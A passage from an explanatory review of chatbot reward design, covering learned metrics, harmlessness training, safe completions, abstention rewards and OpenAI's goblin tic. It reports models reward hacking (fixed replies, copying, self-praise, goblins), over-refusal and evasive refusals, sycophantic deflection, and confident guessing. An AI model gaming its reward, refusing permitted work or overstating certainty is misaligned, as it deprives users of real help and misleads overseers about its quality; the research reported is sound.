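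Li and colleagues noticed that the chatbot tended to hand the conversation back by finishing with a question. Four of its nine sampled replies contain a question, compared with one from the older model, and three of those four contain nothing else. Questions become a problem when they replace an answer, but they aren't a fault in themselves. "About what?" is a reasonable question, and raters in the 2019 study by See and colleagues liked a chatbot that asked a question in two thirds of its turns.

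Their error analysis also describes a loop in which the two agents, both called Daniel and both twelve, keep asking each other's name and age. The loop repeats every three turns, and because the agents alternate, neither ever says the same thing twice in a row. The new-information term compares only an agent's last two turns, so it doesn't penalise the loop. The stopping rules wouldn't end it either, so the conversation would run to the limit and count as a long one.

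Sometimes the chatbot changed the subject to something less relevant, which the researchers attributed to a trade-off in the reward between relevance and avoiding repetition. Both conversations that the paper prints to demonstrate the new model eventually reach "I don't know what you are talking about". In one, the phrase appears at the fifth turn, compared with the fourth for the older model.

Li and colleagues concluded that a hand-written reward can't cover everything that makes a conversation good. They wrote that the system would ideally receive its rewards from people.

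### Learned measures of quality bring the all-purpose reply back

Human judges are slow and expensive, so researchers built networks to imitate them. These networks, called learned metrics, score a reply to a conversation without anyone having to write down what makes a reply good. In *Probing the Robustness of Trained Metrics for Conversational Dialogue Systems*, Deriu, Tuggener and colleagues (2022) tested what happens when a chatbot is trained on such a score. They started with Blenderbot, one of the best chatbots available to researchers at the time, and used six automatic metrics as rewards on three collections of dialogue. They ran each of the 18 combinations ten times and kept the run with the highest score.

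In 13 of the 18, the chatbot ended up giving the same reply to every message. In three, it repeated the other speaker's words, sometimes changing "you" to "I". In two, it filled in a template with words from the conversation. The table gives the results for everyday dialogues, and its correlation column shows how closely each metric tracks human ratings of ordinary replies.

| Metric | Correlation with human ratings | Score of replies by people | What the chatbot learned | Score of the learned strategy |
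|---|---|---|---|---|
| USR, retrieval | 0.56 | 0.928 | Copying | 0.998 |
| USR, language model | 0.14 | 0.409 | Fixed reply | 0.505 |
| USR, combined | 0.56 | 7.90 | Template | 7.09 |
| ATT | 0.15 | 0.0006 | Fixed reply | 0.435 |
| MAUDE | 0.21 | 0.898 | Fixed reply | 0.985 |
| BlenderLM | 0.20 | 0.183 | Fixed reply | 0.239 |

The fixed reply for MAUDE was "I hope it works out for you. What kind of car did you get?" In one printed example, the other speaker has just said that he met his superior yesterday afternoon, and MAUDE scored the reply 0.99 out of 1.

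Optimising for a learned measure of quality brought back the all-purpose reply, in one case with its best-known phrase, "I don't know". On a collection of conversations about emotional experiences, the language-model version of USR led the chatbot to a reply that starts "I don't know what I'm going to do if it doesn't work out." This reply scored 0.912 on average, compared with 0.384 for human-written replies.

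The learned strategy outscored the human replies in 15 of the 18 combinations. A decent correlation with human ratings did little to prevent this. The retrieval version of USR had correlations between 0.52 and 0.61, yet the chatbot still got a nearly perfect score from it by copying or by talking about music to everyone. This is extremal Goodhart again, since the ratings came from ordinary replies and gave the researchers no information about a chatbot that repeats what it has just heard. The combined version of USR held up best against reward training. But when Deriu and colleagues pasted the conversation so far into the reply, that metric scored it 9.43 on everyday dialogues, where human replies scored 7.90.

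Rewarding varied wording would catch some of this evasion. In the eight clearest cases of a fixed reply, distinct words made up 1% or less of all the words the chatbot produced. Copying is harder to catch this way because each new message supplies new words. In the copying cases, distinct words made up between 9% and 19% of the total.

Deriu and colleagues ran the experiment as a stress test, picking the highest-scoring run out of ten and using an objective with no KL penalty. The term "fixed reply" also fits only loosely in five of the 13 cases, where the most common reply made up between 1% and 55% of the output. So we can't tell from the results how often ordinary training ends this way, but they show that a metric people trusted for comparing chatbots could give top scores to replies that nobody would accept.

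### When harmlessness rewarded evasion

Developers of larger assistants faced the opposite pressure, towards uninformative replies. They wanted chatbots to avoid harmful content, and the replies least likely to be harmful are those that say almost nothing.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes the problem at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful replies and, at each turn, picked the more harmful of two replies. The researchers used these comparisons for preference training. Many of the early chatbots then gave the same exaggerated replies to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure.

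The researchers' explanation is that "I can't answer that" is probably enough to get a very good harmlessness score. To give that reply, a model only has to recognise a harmful request, which is much easier to learn than being helpful. This fits their measurements, in which the chatbot's harmlessness scores had reached the top end of the range found in the comparison data while its helpfulness scores were still ordinary.

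The researchers' method of collecting data made the problem worse. Because workers marked the more harmful reply, the chatbot learned what not to say but got no examples of an excellent response to a harmful request. A penalty for dull replies also provides no examples of excellent ones. The researchers would have liked a "hostage negotiator", their nickname for a chatbot that explained what was wrong with a request and perhaps talked the person out of it. In the meantime, they partly solved the problem by training on a larger share of prompts that asked for help.

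Anthropic's researchers call "I can't answer that" evasive, though Thomas and colleagues would class it as a clear non-reply, since nobody could mistake it for an answer. It's also very generic, and it gives no reason, so the user can't tell whether the chatbot lacks the knowledge, isn't allowed to share it, or has misread the question.

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) aimed to train an assistant that was never evasive. They acknowledge that their crowdworkers had rewarded evasiveness, and that after one objectionable message a chatbot could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation. In the new method, a model first criticises and rewrites its own replies to harmful requests, following a short list of written principles. A model, instead of the crowdworkers, then provides the comparisons for preference training by choosing the less harmful of two replies.

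Bai and colleagues report that the resulting assistant was "virtually never evasive". However, when they trained it for too long, it began adding boilerplate such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies to provocative messages, which they call "Goodharting". Asked whether white people are superior to other races, one version said clearly that they aren't, then assured the questioner, "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are." The reply answers the question, but its last few lines would suit nearly any sensitive message, so training had replaced one stock phrase with another.

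The researchers read samples and judged that several changes helped. They rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction and used 16 principles instead of one. Step-by-step reasoning pushed the judging model's stated confidence close to 100% for every choice, so they limited it to between 40% and 60%.

The ratings depended heavily on the instructions given to crowdworkers. In the earlier work, they simply compared replies for harm. For the new tests, Bai and colleagues told them that if two replies were equally harmless, they should prefer one that explained its objections over an evasive one. Under that rule, the older assistant's harmlessness rating fell in the later stages of its training. The researchers suspect that it was becoming more evasive, which its own reward had encouraged. The new assistant had an advantage in the comparison because the old one had been trained to a conflicting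 standard.

### Safe completions

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, also trained its models for years either to comply or to refuse. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) show how badly this could work. They asked o3, an OpenAI model from earlier that year, for technical details about igniting fireworks from a distance. It answered one wording of the request in full but refused a blunter one, saying "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that."

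Their replacement, which OpenAI used in GPT-5, scores the reply instead of sorting the request. The reward is

r = h × s

Here, s runs from 0 for a serious breach of the safety policy to 1 for full compliance, and h measures helpfulness from 0 to 1. A reply can earn a high h by doing what the user asked, or by explaining a refusal well and offering useful alternatives.

Multiplying h and s instead of averaging them makes a large difference to how bare refusals score. The scores for h and s in this table are invented, and the last column shows the result of averaging them.

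| Reply to a risky request | h | s | h × s | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full, dangerous answer | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| "I can't help with that." | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Safe overview with useful alternatives | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

Multiplying the scores gives a bare refusal a sixth of the best score here. Averaging them would give it more than two thirds, leaving the model little reason to learn anything harder. A single zero also makes the whole product zero, whereas in the weighted sum of 2016, other scores could make up for it.

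The researchers gave GPT-5 the version of the fireworks question that o3 had answered. GPT-5 declined to give the figures, explained why, pointed to fire-safety standards and manufacturers' data, and offered to draft a checklist for buying equipment. The reply made clear what was left out, so it wasn't evasive, though the checklist may not have been much help to someone who only wanted the figures.

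To isolate the effect of the reward, Yuan and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers compared the models' replies to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They found the safe-completion model more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained model more helpful 30% of the time. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. The reasoning version of GPT-5 beat o3 on helpfulness by 56% to 32%, though those two models differ in many other ways.

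An automatic grader found the largest gain on malicious requests, where average helpfulness rose by over one point on a scale from 1 to 4. Some of that gain comes from the scale, which gives a hard refusal a 1 by definition. As with the turn count of 2016, the human comparisons are better evidence, because the reviewers chose the more helpful of two replies. In the controlled comparison, the safe-completion model also produced slightly more unsafe replies to malicious requests about illicit behaviour, although the researchers think these were probably less harmful.

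### After the bare refusal

*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compares models trained on a stock refusal statement, on the reasons for refusing, or on both. Models trained on reasons alone answered more of the harmless questions that look dangerous, probably because a reason has to mention something about the request, while a stock sentence can be attached to any request.

A model that refuses less often does not necessarily answer more questions. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) measures "useful compliance", the share of replies that avoid unjustified refusal and score at least 4 out of 5 for both helpfulness and correctness. The researchers tested two training methods on Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small model from 2023, using 200 harmless prompts that tend to trigger refusals.

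| Training method | Refused | Usefully complied | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 19.5% | 68.5% | 12.0% |
| ACTOR, a method for reducing refusals | 14.5% | 72.5% | 13.0% |

Refusals fell by five percentage points and useful replies rose by four. Some replies in the last column may be wrong rather than evasive, but a designer who counted only refusals would have recorded every reply in that column as a success.

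Current models still refuse bluntly at times. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 200 harmful prompts to 16 models, including GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.6, and had another model classify the replies. The models complied fully or partly 21% of the time. Their refusals were mostly explicit, and most models justified them on ethical grounds rather than by citing their own rules or limits. The researchers worry that this could shame people who ask about sensitive matters.

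They also distinguish between an alternative that a model carries out and one that it only offers. A model can add "I'm happy to help with something else" to any refusal, while a useful page on the safe version of the topic has to be about that topic. This distinction matters for a reward like OpenAI's, because a grader that gave credit for offers would bring the stock phrase back. The distinction is hard to automate. The classifying model agreed with human labels 83% of the time on whether a reply had carried out an alternative, compared with 99% on whether the refusal was explicit.

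Current models produce their more fluent evasions when nobody has asked for anything dangerous. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) examines replies to posts from a forum for unpopular opinions. The researchers read the replies that neither agreed nor disagreed, and found that every model produced some that discussed only the least controversial part of a post. When one user accused political groups of hypocrisy and cited hostile comments online, the models remarked that online discussions can become heated. Other replies turned to the user's emotions, with phrases such as "those feelings are real and valid".

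Such replies are grammatical, polite and on topic, and they contain words from the user's message, so none of the older penalties would lower their scores much. They are less clearly failures than "What's yours?", because many people would rather a chatbot didn't take sides in politics. But a chatbot can say that it won't take a side, and the user doesn't learn this from a remark that social media amplifies conflict.

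## When "I don't know" is the right answer

"I don't know" can be a dull reply or an honest abstention, and a penalty on the phrase lowers the score of both. A chatbot penalised for abstaining may guess instead, and a wrong guess is often a hallucination, a plausible falsehood that a model states as fact.

### Why pretrained models make things up

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

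The paper makes a statistical claim about pretraining and a separate claim about how researchers grade models. The statistical claim is that a pretrained model will produce some falsehoods even if everything it learned from was true. To prove it, Kalai and colleagues turn the model into a true-or-false test. They take a mixture of valid statements and random errors, half of each, and count a statement as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. If this test gets a share m of the statements wrong, then

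error rate ≥ 2m − V/E − δ

The error rate is how often the model's own statements are false. V is the largest number of valid replies to any question, and E is the smallest number of wrong ones. A question about someone's birthday has two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones, so V/E is only about 0.005. The last term, δ, measures how badly the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the training text. Pretraining tends to make it small.

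Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it has never seen. On such facts m can approach a half, and the error rate can then approach 100%. Kalai and colleagues estimate how many facts are missing from the training text based on the share that appear exactly once, a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

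Adding "I don't know" to the training text doesn't solve this, because the model learns how often writers admit ignorance, not which facts it lacks itself. Obituary writers, for example, usually know the date of death, so a model trained on their text learns to give a date even when it doesn't know the right one.

The theorem doesn't make hallucination inevitable in a finished chatbot. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never hallucinate if it used only a list of answers and a calculator, and said "I don't know" to everything else. Its δ would be large, because it would abstain far more often than people do in the training text. Later training can teach a chatbot to say "I don't know" more often, but penalising dull replies discourages it from doing so.

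### Why grading rewards a guess

The second claim is that, after pretraining, most tests of language models reward guessing. They give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, while abstaining earns nothing. Even guessing a birthday at random, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, has a higher expected score than saying "I don't know".

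This kind of grading would favour guessing however a model came to have gaps in its knowledge, so the argument doesn't depend on the theorem. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers as right or wrong, with no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a scale from 1 to 10, but its criteria suggest that "I don't know" could score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination.

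Benchmarks affect training indirectly, because developers use the scores to choose between models, data and methods. Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards makes the link more direct, since in its simplest form it trains a model on exactly this scoring rule.

### Objections to the argument

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* that hallucination is inevitable whatever the grading. Their proof uses the halting problem, the task of deciding whether a computer program will ever finish. No algorithm can solve it for every program, so any model that tries must be wrong infinitely often. But their theorem allows the model only two outputs, "halts" and "doesn't halt". A model that could also say "I don't know" wouldn't have to state anything false. They acknowledge that a model can refuse to answer, but count refusal as revealing its incompleteness.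 Their proof shows that no model can answer everything correctly, not that every model must make things up. They also list right-or-wrong grading among the causes of hallucination, so they partly agree with Kalai and colleagues.

Invented references are harder to explain with the statistical claim. Authors publicise their work, so most publications should appear in the training text many times, yet models have often made up citations. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, reply that their lower limit never ruled out other errors, and that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. That is reasonable, but it means that counting facts that appear once in the training text explains only some hallucinations.

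The paper that makes the claim about grading also contains an apparent counterexample to it. GPT-5-mini often abstained on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, although OpenAI developed the model while the usual benchmarks rewarded guessing, so incentives evidently aren't the only influence on whether a model guesses. However, an older model, o4-mini, scored slightly higher on accuracy by answering nearly every question, even though it got more than three quarters of the questions wrong.

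To test the incentive, Kalai and colleagues applied a simple safeguard to four leading models of late 2025. Each model answered a SimpleQA question twice and abstained if it judged that its two answers disagreed. The table's percentages of wrong answers come from subtracting one published score from another, so they may be off by a point.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Correct with safeguard | Wrong with safeguard |
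|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The safeguard prevented many more wrong answers than correct ones, but it lowered every model's accuracy. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it for all four models. When a point is subtracted for each wrong answer, all four score higher with the safeguard than without it.

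Kalai and colleagues want tests to go further and include the scoring rule in the question, which they call an open rubric. People disagree about how bad a wrong answer is, and a model given the rule can adjust to it. The four models abstained more when the stated penalty for a wrong answer was higher. But when the penalty was 3 or 9 points, all of them scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have scored higher by never answering. The researchers also concede that ordinary users rarely say how confident they want a chatbot to be, so a model could pass such tests and still guess too much in everyday use.

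### A reward with three outcomes

Stating the rule had even less effect in an earlier experiment. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, told 11 models that they would lose up to 100 points for a wrong answer and none for "I don't know". On 1,273 medical questions, no model abstained at any penalty. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o's abstentions rose from 5% to 21%, but most models changed little. In one case DeepSeek-V3 wrote that the safest reply was "I don't know", continued with "But if forced to choose", and gave a wrong answer. Most of these models are older than the four in the 2026 experiment, which may explain part of the difference.

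Mohamadi and colleagues concluded that the penalty has to be part of training. Their method, Reinforced Hesitation, gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong answer. (This λ is the cost of an error and has nothing to do with the λ in the 2015 commonness score.) If a model's answer has a probability p of being right, answering earns on average

p − λ(1 − p) = (1 + λ)p − λ

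Abstaining earns 0, so answering pays when

p > λ/(1 + λ)

With λ = 1, the model should answer when it is more than 50% confident, and with λ = 9, when it is more than 90% confident. With λ = 0, the threshold is zero and the reward is the same as ordinary right-or-wrong grading.

Their paper doesn't include a dull-reply penalty, but the same arithmetic shows what one would do. The derivation that follows is added here. Suppose a designer charges d points for every "I don't know", so that abstaining earns −d instead of 0. Answering now pays when (1 + λ)p − λ > −d, which gives

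p > (λ − d)/(1 + λ)

| Cost of a wrong answer (λ) | No charge | Charge of 0.5 | Charge of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| 3 | 75% | 62.5% | 50% |
| 9 | 90% | 85% | 80% |

When λ, the penalty for a wrong answer, is 1, deducting half a point for "I don't know" halves the confidence a model needs before it answers, and deducting one point removes the requirement. Guessing a birthday at random then loses 0.995 points on average, which is still better than losing 1 for admitting ignorance. The same deduction does much less damage when λ is large. Under right-or-wrong grading, where λ is 0, guessing is already the best policy, and any deduction for "I don't know" increases its advantage.

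A designer who wanted to keep the charge could restore a threshold t by raising λ to (t + d)/(1 − t). With a charge of 0.5, for example, the penalty for a wrong answer would have to rise from 1 point to 2 to bring the threshold back to 50%.

The dullness penalty may not be needed. With λ = 1 and no such penalty, a model that is 80% sure of its answer earns 0.6 on average by giving it and nothing by saying "I don't know". The reward for being right already discourages the model from abstaining out of laziness, without penalising it when it honestly doesn't know. This only works where a program can check the answer, which isn't possible for most conversation.

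### Training on the three-way reward

The formula describes an ideal decision-maker whose confidence is accurate. To find out what real models learn, Mohamadi and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on logic puzzles about people who either always tell the truth or always lie. With λ = 0, the model almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With λ between 1 and 5, errors fell below 2%. Those models abstained on 5–10% of the easier puzzles and 60–95% of the harder ones, so they weren't abstaining at random.

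They also trained a larger model, Qwen3.5-4B, on difficult competition mathematics.

| λ | Threshold | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Correct when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 50% | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 67% | 85.8% | 8.2% | 6.1% | 93.4% |
| 5 | 83% | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% | 94.0% |
| 10 | 91% | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.8% | 95.8% |

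Raising λ from 0 to 1 nearly halved the errors and lowered the share of correct answers by less than one percentage point. This is good evidence that a model can learn to say "I don't know" selectively. Most of the questions the model stopped answering were ones it would have got wrong, which also shows how much it was still guessing under the ordinary reward.

A single model given the value of λ in each prompt didn't work as well. Its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points between the lowest and highest penalties, compared with 34 for models each trained on one value.

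### What a charge for abstaining did

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) came close to testing a dullness penalty directly. They trained two small models, Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen-3-4B, on multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams, with "I don't know" as a fifth option. They gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and varied the reward for "I don't know" from negative to positive. A reward of −0.5 for "I don't know" is the same as a dullness penalty of 0.5 with λ = 1.

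| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite: correct / wrong / abstained | Qwen: correct / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 45% / 49% / 7% | 65% / 27% / 7% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 49% / 51% / 0% | 61% / 39% / 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46% / 46% / 7% | 60% / 33% / 7% |
| 0 | 50% | 15% / 6% / 78% | 56% / 27% / 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0% / 0% / 100% | 48% / 10% / 41% |

With a penalty of 0.5 for abstaining, both models stopped abstaining, as the formula predicts. A random choice among four options is right 25% of the time, so at that threshold guessing is never worse than abstaining. Qwen's wrong answers rose from 27% to 39%, and its correct answers didn't increase. Critics of dull-reply penalties fear that models will give unfounded answers instead of admitting ignorance, as Qwen did here.

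The test set had only about 100 questions, so any of these percentages could be off by ten points. The exact figures are less reliable than the findings that abstention disappeared in both models and that it grew steadily as the reward rose.

### When models abstain too often

The bottom rows of that table show the opposite failure. With a reward of 0.3 for abstaining, Granite would be as useless to a user as the chatbots from 2015. It abstained on every question, although it had been able to answer nearly half of them correctly.

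Its reward, however, gave it little incentive to answer. Always abstaining earned 0.3 per question. The more selective version, trained with a reward of 0 for abstaining, would have earned about 0.32 under the same rule, a negligible difference on 100 questions. If a model is wrong half the time, rewarding "I don't know" with 0.3 more or less encourages it to abstain every time.

In the logic puzzles, the model trained with λ = 20 also ended up abstaining on everything and scored 0. Here the training had failed to find a much better policy, since the model trained with λ = 10 scored 0.56 per puzzle when the researchers deducted 20 points for each error. One possible reason is that replies in the wrong format, including ones that ran past the length limit, incurred half the penalty of a wrong answer. Early in training the model often ran past the limit, losing 10 points each time when λ was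 20, so training would have strongly favoured a quick "I don't know".

Models can recover from a phase of abstaining too often. With λ = 10, the abstention rate on easy puzzles jumped to 97% around step 80 and fell back to about 10% by step 300, while the model kept abstaining on nearly all the hard ones.

Jha and colleagues had a related problem with open-ended mathematics. Before training, Granite said "I don't know" to only 0.03% of the problems. Policy gradient can only reinforce replies that the model samples, so reward training never taught it to abstain. They therefore first trained the model to imitate examples in which "I don't know" replaced the answer to every question it had got wrong. With a reward of 0 for abstaining, the resulting model abstained too often, on 96% of the problems, and got 2% right. The version that never abstained got 66% right and 34% wrong, which would have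 earned far more under the same reward.

The right amount of abstention depends on how serious an error is. In the competition mathematics results, going from λ = 5 to λ = 10 prevented 2.5 wrong answers per hundred problems and gave up 19 correct ones. That is worthwhile if an error loses 10 points, but not if it loses 5. A doctor checking a dose would reasonably want a model that abstains more often than one a student uses to check homework.

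### Penalties on hedging

A chatbot can also express doubt while answering, with phrases such as "I think" or "this may be out of date". These phrases fit almost any answer, so a designer could easily class them as dull, and some grading instructions do penalise them.

The clearest example is in the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), which describes an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. During part of its reinforcement learning, a model graded replies against written criteria that called for concise replies and a single, well-defined answer whenever the user expected a choice. In a section on limitations, the developers say the rules also prohibit disclaimers and hedging, such as "I might be wrong". They acknowledge that these phrases can reflect genuine humility but say the grading often penalises them as "non-informative or performative".

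The report says that this may favour replies that sound confident, even on ambiguous or subjective questions, and that the model "may occasionally overstate certainty" as a result. The developers wrote the rules, so their warning is informed, but it isn't an experimental result because they don't measure how often this happens. They suggest that future versions could treat well-founded uncertainty more carefully.

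*Beacon* (2025), a study of sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), uses a prompt that asks a model to choose the better of two replies. The prompt includes an "Anti-Hedging Override", under which a clear, justified and confident stance always beats an overly cautious one. The aim is sensible, since vagueness is an easy way to avoid contradicting somebody. The prompt also states that the more correct answer is always better, but a model that can't tell which answer is correct can only go by how the replies sound, and it may then choose a confident mistake over an honest expression of doubt. *Beacon* uses the prompt to compare replies, but if a developer used those comparisons as a training reward, they would penalise hedging.

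Penalising hedged answers has a slightly different effect from penalising abstention. A model that loses points for "I think it's Canberra" can drop "I think" without changing the answer. An accuracy test would not detect the change, but the user can no longer tell a firm answer from a guess.

### How current models word their mistakes

Many current models already give little warning. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) put 142 factual questions to five open models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b, once in full and once with a crucial detail missing. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The best response to the shortened question is to ask which chief.

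When a question was incomplete, the models asked for clarification or declined to answer 34% of the time. Otherwise they picked an interpretation and answered, and 52% of those answers were wrong, compared with 39% for the complete questions. The models mentioned the missing detail or stated what they had assumed in only 27 of 471 answers to the incomplete questions.

Across both kinds of question, the models hedged in only 25% of their wrong answers, compared with 11% of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged answers 40% of the time, so a hedge was some evidence of an error. But wording separated right from wrong answers with a score of only 0.56, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Wrong answers contained a hedge only slightly more often when the question was incomplete (27%) than when it was complete (22%).

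Sadi and colleagues say their study shows how the models behave, not why. The pattern fits what Kalai and colleagues would expect from right-or-wrong grading, and it also fits a penalty on hedging. But it could equally come from imitating confident writers, or from the experiment's instruction to answer "accurately and concisely", since leaving out qualifications makes an answer shorter. The study didn't compare models with different training rewards, so it can't separate these explanations. The researchers also tested no proprietary models, and they put words such as "likely" in a middle category instead of counting them as hedges.

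The study's two raters at first marked many replies such as "I'm not sure which team you're referring to" as incorrect, even though the study's rules counted them as abstentions. The raters agreed with each other so closely that the usual check on raters missed the mistake. A later audit changed 247 labels, 238 of them on replies to the incomplete questions.

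## What learned rewards for style do to today's chatbots

A reward based on judgments of style should work better than penalising a fixed list of dull phrases, because a grader can consider the whole reply. But nobody has written down exactly what such a reward favours, and its designers may find out only from what the chatbot starts to write.

### OpenAI's goblins

The best-documented case is in OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026), a report on why ChatGPT kept putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into its metaphors.

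OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after launching GPT-5.1. Users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so staff checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked them to include the word in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. This didn't seem especially alarming at the time. With GPT-5.4, mentions of these creatures increased again, and staff investigated more closely.

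Most of ChatGPT's mentions of "goblin" came from the "Nerdy" personality, an optional setting in which the model was instructed to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". This setting produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions, which is about 78 times as many per response as in the rest of ChatGPT's output.

The instructions explain some of the whimsy, but OpenAI suspected that training had amplified it. Staff used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, it gave higher scores to the outputs with either word.

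That figure counts datasets, so it doesn't show how much higher the scores were. The comparison also can't separate the effect of goblins from that of playfulness in general, because a reply that mentions a goblin is probably playful in other ways. A better test would replace only the goblin and score both versions. Goblins could have become more common even if the reward favoured only playfulness, since a model that learns to joke more will also use more of whatever comes with its jokes.

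OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, yet mentions of goblins grew by nearly the same proportion in samples without those instructions. The same weights produce replies with and without the instructions, and nothing in reinforcement learning confines a habit to the setting where it was rewarded. A KL penalty would do little to stop such a rare word from spreading. If "goblin" went from appearing in one reply in 5,000 to one in 1,000, that change alone would add only about 0.0008 to the KL divergence.

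The last step was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example replies. Developers often take these examples from a model's own outputs, and if some contain goblins, the next round of training reinforces the habit even without a style reward. OpenAI found many goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. After further investigation, it also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did. This fits the explanation, but OpenAI doesn't report testing it directly by training a model without the recycled examples.

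### The remedies, and what the case leaves open

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the misfiring style reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training, so staff added an instruction to Codex as a stopgap. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which forbids mentioning six named creatures or any other animal unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's query.

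An online essay, *The Goblins Are the Paperclips*, describes the fix as "asking the model nicely not to do it". That is true only of the Codex instruction, since removing the reward and filtering the data both act on the cause. The essay is more convincing when it predicts that the next such habit "probably won't be a noun", because a filter for creature words would not catch, say, a favourite sentence rhythm. People noticed the goblins because the word is conspicuous. OpenAI says the investigation left it with new tools for auditing model behaviour, and if those tools can find less conspicuous habits, they matter more than the filter.

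The case shows reward misspecification, since nobody had asked for goblins. It isn't an example of a dull-reply penalty backfiring, because OpenAI was rewarding playfulness, not penalising dullness. The two overlap a little, because training that makes playful replies more probable must make plainer ones less so, but the report doesn't say whether Nerdy replies became any less generic. It also doesn't say that answers got worse, and it calls a single "little goblin" harmless, even charming.

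### Stories written to please a judge

Researchers working on creative writing train models directly on judges' scores, so their work shows more closely how models respond to a learned reward for good style.

*POLARIS* (2026) describes training small models to write long stories, with a leading language model scoring each story on a detailed list of criteria. Models optimised towards the positive criteria produced "systematically purple prose", so the researchers added a negative criterion for overwrought language. The list also included a negative criterion for predictability and cliché, which is similar to penalising a chatbot for dull replies.

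In *Writing-Zero* (2025), a model trained on the scores of an ordinary reward model exploited it by adding explanations of its own merits to what it wrote. This self-praise made up 22% of its average output, compared with 4% when the reward model wrote a critique before judging and 10% in a model that had only imitated examples.

Like OpenAI, other developers respond to exploits after they appear, in this case by adding penalties. In the creative-writing run of *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, the first penalty, at step 10, was for dialogue that sounds deep but means nothing, such as "I want to die." followed by "You are dead." Another, at step 15, was for garbled text, including stray Chinese characters in English sentences. By step 85, the penalty was for a much subtler habit, writing stories that build a whole society around toothpaste or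 bridge engineering as an allegory for one emotional lesson.

### Suppressing stock phrases

Some developers go back to the list and try to make it work better. In *Antislop*, Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) call the phrases that language models overuse "slop". They compared 2,000 stories by Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google, with human writing. The name "Elara" was about 85,000 times as common in the model's stories, and hearts hammering against ribs were about 1,200 times as common.

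They tested four ways of suppressing such phrases.

Token banning, the crudest way to suppress a phrase, forbids the phrase's first token. If the model writes "catatonic" as "cat" plus "atonic", banning "catatonic" also bans every other word that starts with the token "cat".

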